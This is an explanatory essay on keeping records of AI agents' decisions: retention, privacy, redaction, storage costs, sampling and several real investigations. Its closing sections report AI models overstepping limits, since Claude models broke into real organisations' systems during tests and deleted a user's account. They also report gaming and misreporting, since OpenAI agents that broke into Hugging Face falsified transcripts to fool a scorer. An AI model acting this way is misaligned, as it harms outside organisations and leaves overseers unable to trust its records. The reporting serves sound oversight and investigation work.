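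The publishers report that OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. A company can therefore reduce its users' privacy by keeping logs for years and still lack the information a reviewer needs to interpret them.

### Private chats as evidence and as property

Chats can also become evidence about the people who wrote them. A *Washington Post* review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. The true number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in lawsuits and investigations never becomes public. These chats generally lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer, doctor or therapist.

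A teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a question about what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The teenager's side settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. A lawyer at Morgan & Morgan said the chats did not affect the outcome.

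Chat records can also protect people. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida man who had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Police found that he had also sent her anonymous messages, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Those accounts are few compared with the number of ChatGPT users, but the users could not have known in advance which chats would matter.

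A company that goes bankrupt may not keep its promises about users' records. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets. It argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data to a buyer (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected that the company had promised users it would never sell their data.

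The proposed sale of Character.AI included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The only bidder named at that point offered $10 million for the platform and the data, or less than 50 cents per US account. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the bidder was a company set up one day before Character.AI picked it, and that 2.1 million of the users were minors. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, compared bankruptcy to a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

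In response to the objections, the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data. In early December, Character.AI announced that another bid, of more than $32 million, had won the auction, subject to the court's approval. The buyer would receive user data, including chats in which adults had confided in the service, but not the accounts or data of people under 18.

If a lender fails, its decision records could be sold to a debt collector or an advertiser, who would find them valuable. A privacy assessment limited to the lender's own plans for the records would miss this risk.

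### Medical notes without the recording

Some companies that make AI medical note-takers limit what their records expose by deleting the most sensitive source, the audio. The software records a conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the medical record. After the doctor corrects and signs the note, the company deletes the recording, sometimes within minutes.

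A recording of a medical consultation captures the patient's voice, which can identify them even if nobody says their name. It may also include a relative in the room or a confession that the doctor would never write down. Patients may speak less freely if they know that the hospital will keep the recording for years.

If a hospital deletes the recording and transcript of a consultation and keeps only the note, a reviewer can't check the note against what people said. Suppose a patient says "I stopped taking the tablets" and the note says that the patient is taking them. The reviewer can't tell whether the software transcribed the words wrongly, the patient misspoke or the doctor made a bad correction. If the hospital kept the transcript, the reviewer could see whether the error arose when the software summarised it, but not whether the transcript was right. Without the recording, the hospital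 also couldn't run a newer transcription model on the same conversation.

The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose note-taker had handled an estimated seven million medical visits, deleted the audio for data-safety reasons. The tool was based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts of short recordings contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and judged 38 percent of those inventions harmful. The study needed the original audio to measure these errors. It tested 2023 versions of Whisper on recordings that were not of medical visits, so current note-takers may do better.

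A hospital could reduce the loss by keeping each recording until the patient has had time to read the note, and longer if the patient disputes it. It could also keep a small sample of recordings from patients who agree. Staff could use the sample to measure how often the software makes mistakes, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about a visit that wasn't included.

### Technical compromises

An organisation can also try to keep the record but remove, or restrict access to, the information that identifies the person. The table applies six methods to the credit-limit cut, using invented details.

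| Method | What the ordinary log would contain | Question that a reviewer may be unable to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | "[NAME] missed a payment to [COMPANY] in [DATE]" | Was the missed payment recent enough to count under the lending policy? |
| Pseudonym | The full decision, filed under "customer K7" | Is this the customer who complained, once the list linking codes to names is gone? |
| Destroyed key | The time of the decision and a block of unreadable text | What did the credit report say? |
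| Separate store | The action and a pointer to a locked copy of the credit report | Did the report support the agent's reason, if the reviewer has no access? |
| Aggregate summary | "212 limit changes, 130 of them after a missed payment" | Why did the agent cut this customer's limit? |
| Telemetry without content | "Limit tool called at 09:15; 3,100 tokens in, 240 out" | What limit did the agent set? |

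Redaction software finds names, account numbers and similar details, then removes them or replaces them with labels. Even very accurate software can miss many details in a large log. Norgeot and colleagues (2020) report that their program Philter caught 99.46 percent of the identifying details in a test set of clinical notes. At that rate, a log with a million such details would still contain about 5,400 after redaction. A program can miss fewer by deleting anything doubtful, but this can also remove evidence, as OpenAI's 19 billion redactions showed.

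The text that remains can also identify people. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 infer facts such as location and income from Reddit users' comments. Its first guess was right up to 85 percent of the time. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used AI with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to particular published works, even though Anthropic had removed identifying details before publishing the interviews. In *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critic of the ChatGPT order similarly doubted that anonymised chats would stay private. The court's restrictions on who may use the chats therefore probably protect users more than the redactions do.

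Redaction can also hide discrimination. An auditor needs customers' ages to find out whether the agent treated older customers worse. Analysts who lack data on ethnicity often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which are among the first details that redaction software removes.

Pseudonyms preserve more of the evidence, because a reviewer can still follow one customer through several decisions. The lender replaces each name with a code and stores the list of codes and names separately. But a pattern of behaviour can identify someone as surely as a name. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon traced user 4417749 to a woman in Georgia from her searches.

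Card records are just as revealing. *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (de Montjoye et al., 2015) examined three months of card purchases by 1.1 million people, without names or account numbers. The shop and date of four purchases singled out 90 percent of them. Somebody with a few of the customer's receipts could probably find "customer K7" in the lender's files. Under the GDPR, pseudonymous records are still personal data for the lender, which holds the list linking codes to names. The EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that they may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone.

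The lender can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key. To erase the text, it destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in old backups. Engineers call this crypto-shredding. The encrypted blocks stay where they are, so a hash chain built on them still works.

The method fails if somebody has backed up the key, or if the same information survives elsewhere in readable form, such as in the agent's memory or a tester's spreadsheet. A hash of the original text can also reveal the information. A US social security number has only a billion possible values, so an ordinary graphics card can hash them all within seconds and find the match. The lender can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into each hash and destroying that value along with the key. Erasure is also irreversible, so if the customer asks for it in May and learns in June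 that the cut was based on a false report, the evidence is gone.

Separate stores avoid that finality. The everyday log records that the agent read a document and changed a limit, while the document sits in a locked store. A reviewer has to give a reason for opening the store, and the system logs each access. An engineer fixing a fault may never need to see the customer's name, and an investigator can still get the full text. This is probably the best of the six for a lender that has to explain individual decisions, but it depends on people following the rules. An administrator can misuse access, a thief can steal the contents, and a court or a new owner can change who may open the store. The lender also has to keep both parts for the same period, or the log will eventually point to documents that no longer exist.

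Aggregate summaries contain no individual records, and they can reveal patterns that a single case can't, such as an unusual number of credit limit cuts among older customers. But summaries of small groups can expose individuals. Suppose a report puts the average credit limit of ten customers at $6,000, and after one of them leaves, the next report puts the average of the other nine at $6,400. If nobody else's limit changed, the departed customer's limit was $2,400 (60,000 − 57,600). More elaborate versions of this calculation can work on large datasets. In a test, the US Census Bureau combined its published 2010 tables with commercial data and correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population. Adding small random errors to the published figures makes people harder to identify but also makes the figures less accurate.

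The last method is often a default rather than a deliberate choice. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for calls to language models. By default, these leave out the system instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the values passed to tools. The remaining record includes the model name, the timing, the number of tokens and any error. That is enough to investigate a slow or failing agent, and leaving out the content keeps private messages out of monitoring tools that many engineers can open.

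A team that installs such software may think it is logging the content of its agent's decisions when it is logging only that they happened. Developers can turn on content logging, or save the content in a separate store and put a reference to it in the log. One risk of turning on content logging is that a developer does it to fix a fault and forgets to turn it off. Error messages can contain personal data even when content logging is off.

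### Who benefits from deletion

People who favour short retention by default point out that nobody can steal, sell or subpoena a record that no longer exists. Any record can leak, but most will never matter to a dispute. Access rules and privacy policies are promises about future behaviour, and the Character.AI sale shows how quickly a company's situation can change. They also object to making millions of uninvolved people give up their privacy to settle a lawsuit between a few parties, which was OpenAI's main complaint about the preservation order.

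Their opponents answer that the organisation usually chooses what to delete and when, and often knows more than the people affected. In the OpenAI case, the publishers allege that the company searched its API logs for the examples in the Times's complaint soon after the lawsuit began, and that it destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If both claims are true, only OpenAI had the chance to search the deleted logs. A customer who lost credit is in a worse position than a newspaper with lawyers, and may not know that an agent made the decision. Even if the lender cites privacy as its reason, deleting the customer's file then protects the lender from the customer.

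Part of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of records alike. A record of someone asking a chatbot about an illness is mostly about that person, and there is a strong case for letting them delete it. But a record of a lender cutting someone's credit is also about the lender's conduct, so the lender shouldn't be free to decide alone how soon to delete it. The lender could keep a compact decision record in a locked store until the time limit for claims has passed, and delete the surrounding conversation much earlier. The drawback is that the deleted conversation might have included the customer's warning that the credit report was wrong.

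The lender could also send the customer a copy of the decision record with the notice of the cut. The customer could then keep the evidence for as long as they wanted, even after the lender deleted its own copy. Lenders may resist, since the record could reveal how they detect fraud or give the customer grounds to sue.

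## What storage costs, and what sampling loses

A lender's cost of storing complete traces depends less on how many decisions its agent makes than on how often the agent's software saves the same text.

### Why agent logs grow fast

An agent's prompt grows with every step if the scaffolding resends the whole history, as *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The first call contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000. If the lender logs every call with its full context, it stores

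2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens

although only 200,000 of them are new. At roughly four bytes per token, the log takes up 40 MB instead of 0.8 MB, and doubling the number of steps would make it about four times as large. The same repetition raises the model bill. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), the share of the cost that came from rereading old context rose with its length, from 13 to 53 percent in one set of traces and from 30 to 73 percent in another.

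*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data eight agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) leave on disk. Each framework used the same model to answer five questions about ten documents totalling 600 KB. LangGraph left 5.10 MB per task and OpenAI's Agents SDK left 0.33 MB. Both answered every question correctly and kept enough to rebuild the conversation. LangGraph left more because it saves the full history again at every step. When an agent checked one 2 KB status file 200 times, LangGraph left 323 MB, although 200 copies of the file come to 0.4 MB.

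They also measured a business system that prepares supply-chain quotes. One task made 184 model calls and left 131 MB of data, of which 2.6 MB was the finished work. The median across eight tasks was only 715 KB, so a company that plans its storage around the median task could badly underestimate the total.

### Storing each piece once

Content-addressed storage avoids the repetition. The software computes a hash of each piece of text and saves the text only if the store doesn't already have a piece with that hash. The log records each model call as a list of hashes, and a reviewer's software rebuilds the prompt by looking them up in order. In the 100-step example, the lists contain 5,050 hashes of 32 bytes each, which adds 0.16 MB to the 0.8 MB of text.

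Yu and colleagues wrote a program of about 300 lines that does this to existing logs. It made the logs of seven frameworks 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller, and all 310 files passed their checks when restored. In a separate test on six frameworks' ordinary logs, they rebuilt the conversation behind each of 194 model calls and found no errors, though they took the boundaries between calls from another record. Only two of the six frameworks had stored the system prompt, so the lender would have to save each version of its system prompt itself.

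The method removes only exact copies. LangGraph's snapshots change slightly from step to step, so the program left 0.50 MB per task, while ordinary compression would leave about 0.04 MB. But readers have to unpack a compressed archive before they can read any of it, whereas a content-addressed store can return a single piece.

Sharing pieces between records makes deletion harder. If 500 customers' records refer to version 7 of the lending policy, the lender can't delete the policy along with one customer's record. Removing a record's reference to a credit report also leaves the report in the store, so the software has to find and delete pieces that no record refers to any more. Crypto-shredding limits the savings from sharing because it encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, and identical text encrypted with different keys can't be stored as a single shared copy. The lender can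 still share prompts and policies, which contain no personal data and probably account for much of the repetition between customers.

### A year's bill

Yu and colleagues calculate that LangGraph's default settings would produce 51 GB of logs a day for a system running 10,000 tasks daily. Keeping only the latest snapshot of each task, which still contains the whole conversation, would reduce that to 3.1 GB.

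Amazon's log service, CloudWatch, charges $0.50 per GB to take logs in, $0.03 per GB per month to keep them and $0.005 per GB for each search, according to SigNoz's *CloudWatch Pricing Without the Confusion [Part 1]*. Google Cloud's cheapest storage class, meant for archives, costs about $0.0012 per GB per month, based on its *Cloud Storage pricing*. The table shows the yearly cost once a full year of logs has built up.

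| Item | 51 GB a day | 3.1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the logs into CloudWatch | $9,300 | $570 |
| Keeping a year of logs in CloudWatch | Up to $6,700 | Up to $410 |
| Searching the whole year's logs once a day | $34,000 | $2,100 |
| Keeping a year of logs in Google's archive class instead | $250 | $15 |

The second row is an upper limit because CloudWatch compresses the logs it keeps. Most lenders don't need to search a whole year of logs every day, but loading the logs alone costs more than storing them. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs* explains that a search scans every byte in the chosen logs and dates, and recommends indexing the fields that people search most. With an index on customer numbers, a reviewer could find one credit cut without paying to scan everyone else's records.

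Archive storage has extra charges. At Google's prices, reading the full year of larger logs back would cost about $870, more than three times the cost of storing them for the year. Google also bills for at least 365 days, even if the lender deletes the data sooner. Saving each task as a separate file would add about $180 a year in writing fees, twelve times the cost of storing the smaller logs. The lender can avoid most of these fees by bundling many tasks into one file, but it would then have to rewrite the bundle to delete one customer's record.

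Storage prices may also rise. Storadera, a small storage provider, raised its price from €7 to €7.95 per terabyte per month in August 2026. Kannisto (*Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*, 2026) explains that large hard drives had more than tripled in price over the previous year.

Even so, loading the larger logs into CloudWatch and keeping them for a year costs less than half a cent per task. The quoting system produced about 56 MB per round of work, eleven times as much as LangGraph's default, so its logs would cost around five cents. That is too little to justify keeping no record of a decision that removed $7,500 of credit. Yu and colleagues also consider disk prices a smaller concern than the obligations that come with keeping data.

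### Sampling at the start

Operators of very busy systems often save money by sampling, which means keeping only some of their records. In head sampling, the simplest method, the software decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes the usual version, in which the software uses the trace identifier to select a fixed share of traces, such as 5 percent. Every service that handles the task can reach the same decision from the same identifier. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* similarly recommends that later records follow the decision made for the first one. Without such coordination, if the lender and the credit bureau each kept a random 10 percent of their records, only 1 percent of decisions would have records from both.

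Head sampling costs little and works well for statistics. OpenTelemetry notes that 1 percent of a busy system's traces can accurately represent the other 99 percent. But a customer who disputes a cut to their credit limit needs the trace of that decision, and at a 5 percent sampling rate there is a 95 percent chance that the system didn't keep it.

The lender probably doesn't need to sample. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces per second, and perhaps avoiding it at tens of small traces per second or fewer. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day starts a new one about every nine seconds. Its traces are larger than those of an ordinary web request, but storing repeated text only once is a better way to save space than sampling.

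### Sampling after the outcome

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace once the trace is finished, or nearly so. The software can then, for example, keep every trace with an error and a small share of the rest. It has to collect all of a trace's records in one place and hold them until it decides, which takes extra memory and network capacity, as *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) points out.

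*The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) tested both methods on an application with certain unusual requests marked. Head sampling at 1 percent caught about 1 percent of them. Tail sampling was supposed to catch them all, but at peak load 98.8 percent of the traces it captured were incoherent, and it produced fewer usable traces of the marked requests than head sampling did. Tail sampling is harder still with agents, because a task may wait overnight for a manager's approval. If the software stops waiting too soon, it decides whether to keep the trace before the manager has answered.

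Tail sampling also misses any harm that nobody has noticed by the time the software decides which traces to keep. The credit cut produced no error, and a typical tail sampler would have discarded its trace long before the bureau's correction arrived. A rule that keeps disputed cases has a similar weakness, because it loses the records of customers who complain late or don't know they have grounds to complain.

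*SampleHST* (2022) groups similar traces and is more likely to keep those from small groups, so it can catch an unusual case that nobody wrote a rule for. It is less suited to catching a harm that happens every day. If the agent routinely cut older customers' limits without good reason, those traces would form a large group and look normal.

A random sample can catch routine harms that trigger no alert. Suppose the agent makes 40 wrongful cuts and only four trigger an immediate alert. A rule that keeps only traces with alerts loses the other 36. If the lender also keeps a random 10 percent of the remaining traces, it has about a 98 percent chance of keeping at least one of the 36 (1 − 0.9³⁶), which may be enough to start an investigation. But on average 32 of those customers would still have no trace of their case. The lender should store the sampling rate with each trace, because an analyst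 has to count each randomly kept trace ten times, just as analysts use propensities to weight actions.

### Sampling each record separately

Software can also decide separately whether to keep each record within a trace. If it chooses at random, it will often discard records needed to reconstruct a decision. Suppose a reviewer needs five records to explain the credit cut: the credit report, the model call, the manager's approval, the limit change and the letter. If the software keeps each record independently with probability r, the chance of having all five is r⁵. At 10 percent, that is one in 100,000. Keeping 10 percent of whole traces takes the same space on average and preserves all five records in one case out of ten.

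With a million decisions, whole-trace sampling would leave about 100,000 complete chains. Separate sampling would leave about ten, along with fragments of about 410,000 others. A reviewer who found the limit change without the approval might wrongly conclude that no manager was involved.

Choosing records deliberately can work better. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes using knowledge of the program's code to select records within a trace, instead of keeping or discarding the whole trace. For example, the lender could keep the five records above for every decision and discard routine timing data, but someone would have to know in advance which records a reviewer will need.

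### The chance that a record survives until review

Sampling and deletion combine. If the lender keeps a share s of its records for a retention period R, and a review comes after a delay D, then

chance that the record survives until review = s × P(D ≤ R)

where P(D ≤ R) is the probability that the review comes within the retention period. If delays follow an exponential distribution, in which reviews are most frequent soon after the decision and steadily rarer later, and the average delay is m, this probability is 1 − e^(−R/m). The table shows the results when the lender keeps every record at first (s = 1).

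| Retention period | Average delay of 90 days | Average delay of two years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 4% |
| Six months | 87% | 22% |
| 25 months | Over 99% | 65% |
| Five years | Over 99% | 92% |

With 10 percent sampling, each figure falls to a tenth, so six-month retention would preserve only 8.7 percent of the records needed for reviews with an average delay of 90 days. The two columns also show that relying on a single average delay is risky, because six months may be enough for most complaints but still lose most of the evidence for lawsuits.

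The formula assumes that the chance of keeping a record doesn't depend on whether someone will later review it. With tail sampling, s should be the share kept among decisions that people later question, which may be very different from the overall share. If the explanation depends on records in several places, the shortest retention period limits how long it can be reconstructed.

The lender also has to estimate the delays. If it has always deleted records after 30 days, it will have completed few reviews after that point, so its files will make delays look shorter than they are. It should count every complaint, including those it couldn't investigate.

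### Keeping some decisions longer

A tiered scheme keeps all records for a short time and only some of them for longer. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 accounts a day and changes the limit on 200 of them, and reviews come after 90 days on average.

| Scheme | Traces stored at any time | Survival if the limit changed | Survival if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for 30 days | 300,000 | 28% | 28% |
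| A random 10% for five years | 1.8 million | 10% | 10% |
| Everything for 30 days, limit changes for five years | 660,000 | Over 99% | 28% |
| Everything for six months, limit changes for five years | 2.2 million | Over 99% | 87% |
| Everything for five years | 18.3 million | Over 99% | Over 99% |

For individual disputes, the third scheme is much better than random sampling and needs about a third of the space. But cost alone doesn't rule out the last scheme. With compact traces of 0.31 MB, keeping everything for five years would cost about $1,300 a year in Google's standard storage, so privacy would be the main reason to delete the rest. At 56 MB per trace, it would cost about $230,000 a year, and tiers would save a substantial amount of money.

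Another kind of tiering moves old records to cheaper storage without deleting any. AWS re:Post recommends this for logs that companies must keep for years, and OpenTelemetry suggests it for traces left out of a sample. A reviewer can still get the evidence, but waits longer and pays a retrieval fee.

A scheme that deletes records needs a rule for which decisions are consequential. The engineers who configure the logs often write that rule, perhaps starting from a vendor's defaults, without input from the people the decisions affect. Engineers may overlook decisions to do nothing. If a customer asks for a higher credit limit and the agent leaves it at $2,500, the account doesn't change, but the customer may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Letting the agent rate its own decisions would be worse, because an agent that misjudged a case could also misjudge its importance.

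It is safer to base the rule on the type of action and to have compliance staff approve it. The lender could keep every trace in which the agent changed an account, refused a request or contacted a customer, and store these traces for at least the legal minimum period. It should also keep a random sample of the rest to check whether the rule misses anything important.

Any trace that draws a complaint should move into the longer tier, but this works only if the customer can complain before the first tier ends. A US lender may take up to 30 days to notify a customer of a credit cut, so a 30-day first tier could end on the day the notice is sent. The lender should count the first tier from the date of the notice, or from the end of the task if no notice is due.

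## What reviewers could and could not reconstruct

Real reviewers have faced most of the same problems as the lender's imaginary one. After a car crash and in a dispute over police reports, they lacked a record because somebody had lost it or never kept it. In two investigations of AI agents in 2026, they had more text than they could read and still struggled to explain what the agents had done.

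### The data from a fatal Tesla crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Carrier Management (2026), he bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

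The car had recorded the crash in detail. Within about three minutes, its computer packed camera video and other data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company, Electrek (2025) reported from the trial. After Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion without immediately erasing its contents.

The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the data from May 2023 onwards. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Tesla had the snapshot all along, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its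 central database, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Both accounts could be true if the deletion removed the database entry but left the files on a server where nobody could easily find them.

The police had an earlier chance to recover the data. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the unit that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the unit could start a software update that overwrote the unlinked file.

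In 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers got the units back from the Highway Patrol and hired a self-described hacker who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the unit to see what it held. The hacker objected and worked from an exact copy of its contents. Five and a half years after the crash, he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it.

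The recovered data showed that the car recognised a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, that was about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also argued that separate log data showed the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet away, which would be nearly four seconds before impact.

These measurements did not settle who was to blame. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was pending in July.

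The data also did not show why Tesla had failed to produce them. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence, while its lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" but honest. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data.

The reconstruction succeeded because the car had not fully deleted the data and the police had kept the hardware, neither of which can be relied on. Vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman described another possible source to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), a memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data from as far back as the car's purchase. But its format is proprietary and hard to read. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and he could not extract the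 data from a similar crash today.

### Police reports without a first draft

Axon, which sells body cameras to police, also sells Draft One, an AI tool that drafts police reports from the camera's audio. The officer edits the draft, copies it into the police department's system and approves it. The department then has the final report and, if it kept the footage, a recording of what people said.

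Reviewers of a police report written with Draft One cannot see the AI's original text, which disappears when the officer closes the window, according to a July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Draft One saves no later versions either, and nothing in the finished report distinguishes the AI's sentences from the officer's. If the officer generated several drafts, nobody can check whether the AI interpreted the same audio differently each time.

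Suppose a driver says "yeah" while an officer is talking, and the final report states that the driver admitted to drinking. A defence lawyer can play the recording and argue that "yeah" only meant "I'm listening". But the lawyer can't find out whether the AI invented the admission and the officer missed it, or the officer added it to an accurate draft. An error by the AI would suggest a software problem that might affect many other cases, while an addition by the officer would raise doubts about the officer's honesty. Running the tool again on the same audio wouldn't settle this, because the tool might write something different.

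EFF argues that this also gives a dishonest officer an excuse. If the officer's testimony contradicts the report, the officer can blame the AI, and nobody can easily disprove it. The group quotes an Axon product manager who said in a public discussion that the company doesn't store the original draft "by design", because it doesn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. In a criminal case, prosecutors may have to give the defence evidence that helps the accused, and saved drafts would be more material to search and hand over.

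Axon gave a different justification to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. It compared Draft One to ordinary police work, in which departments have long kept only the final, approved report. An officer must also edit, review and approve every report and is responsible for its contents. The comparison is reasonable with respect to legal responsibility. But when an officer writes a report alone, a lawyer who finds an error knows who wrote it and can question that person. With Draft One, the error could have come from the officer or the AI, and the lawyer can question only the officer, who may not remember which sentences the AI wrote.

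Outsiders have had trouble even finding out which reports the AI helped write. EFF sent public records requests to dozens of police agencies and found that Axon's product gave agencies no way to pick out reports with AI-generated text. An agency could make these reports searchable by adding a keyword, but only if it did so beforehand. Unless these reports can be identified, nobody can compare them with others to see whether they contain more errors.

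California responded with Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. If an officer uses AI to write an official report, the report must disclose this, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the AI's first draft and a record of who used the AI and which footage the draft was based on.

With the first draft, the defence lawyer could see whether the admission of drinking came from the AI. If it appears only in the final version, somebody added it later, probably the officer. The law leaves gaps. An officer who generated five drafts has to keep only the first, and the record doesn't have to include the model version. Members of the public gain less than defendants, since California exempts the narrative part of police reports from its public records law. Still, keeping a page or two of text for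 each report removes most of the uncertainty about who wrote what.

### Anthropic's models in outside systems

Anthropic had a much fuller record when it investigated its Claude models in 2026. During security tests, the models had to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. They had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had saved transcripts of what the models wrote, the actions they took and the results that came back. It also still had the models, so it could rerun them from any point in a transcript.

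Nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not detected anything.

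The search had missed a set of transcripts. While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. If it had kept transcripts for only six months, it could have deleted the record of this incident before anyone looked at it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

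The transcripts were good evidence of what the models did. For example, they show that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user records and deleted a user's account. But Anthropic made mistakes when describing events. It first wrote that a model had entered several neighbouring systems, then corrected the number of systems to one.

Motive was much harder to establish. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

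The change came from experiments that started from the transcripts. The table shows the main experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model whose conduct worried Anthropic most.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the original reasoning with the judgement of fresh copies of the model | The original recognised the results of its actions as signs of the real internet 1% of the time; fresh copies, shown one result at a time, did so 79% of the time | A model doesn't write down everything that influences it |
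| Stop the transcript partway and ask about real-world harm | The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that the answer was private | Answers depend on how the question is worded |
| Add signs that the internet was real, then rerun the next steps | At one point, the share of runs that mentioned this rose from 11% to 88%, but out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45% | The rerun uses simulated responses from outside systems |
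| Examine the model's internal activity | In 44 of 234 places where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool gave a sign that they were real | The tool can produce false explanations |

The third result is strong evidence against the July explanation. If the model had acted only because it thought nothing was real, clearer evidence should have reduced the harmful actions. The actions stopped only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

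Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of reruns in which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero. A reviewer who had only the transcript might have guessed wrongly which kind of warning would work.

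The experiments also changed the interpretation of an event that the transcript had recorded correctly. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign about its newest model. When Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases, so the original stop may have been luck. A log of one run can't show how likely the system was to act as it did.

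Anthropic's conclusions remain uncertain. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and it relied heavily on language models to classify the results because people could not check them all. It also has an interest in how the public sees its products. To let others test the analysis, it published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement gives METR access to further transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks.

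### Agents that falsified their transcripts

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR led an outside investigation of the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

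Some messages and activity were missing from the record, and agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators saw only small-scale falsification, which was meant to fool an automated scorer that the agents wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks. An agent can therefore have a motive to falsify its records even if it isn't trying to deceive an investigator.

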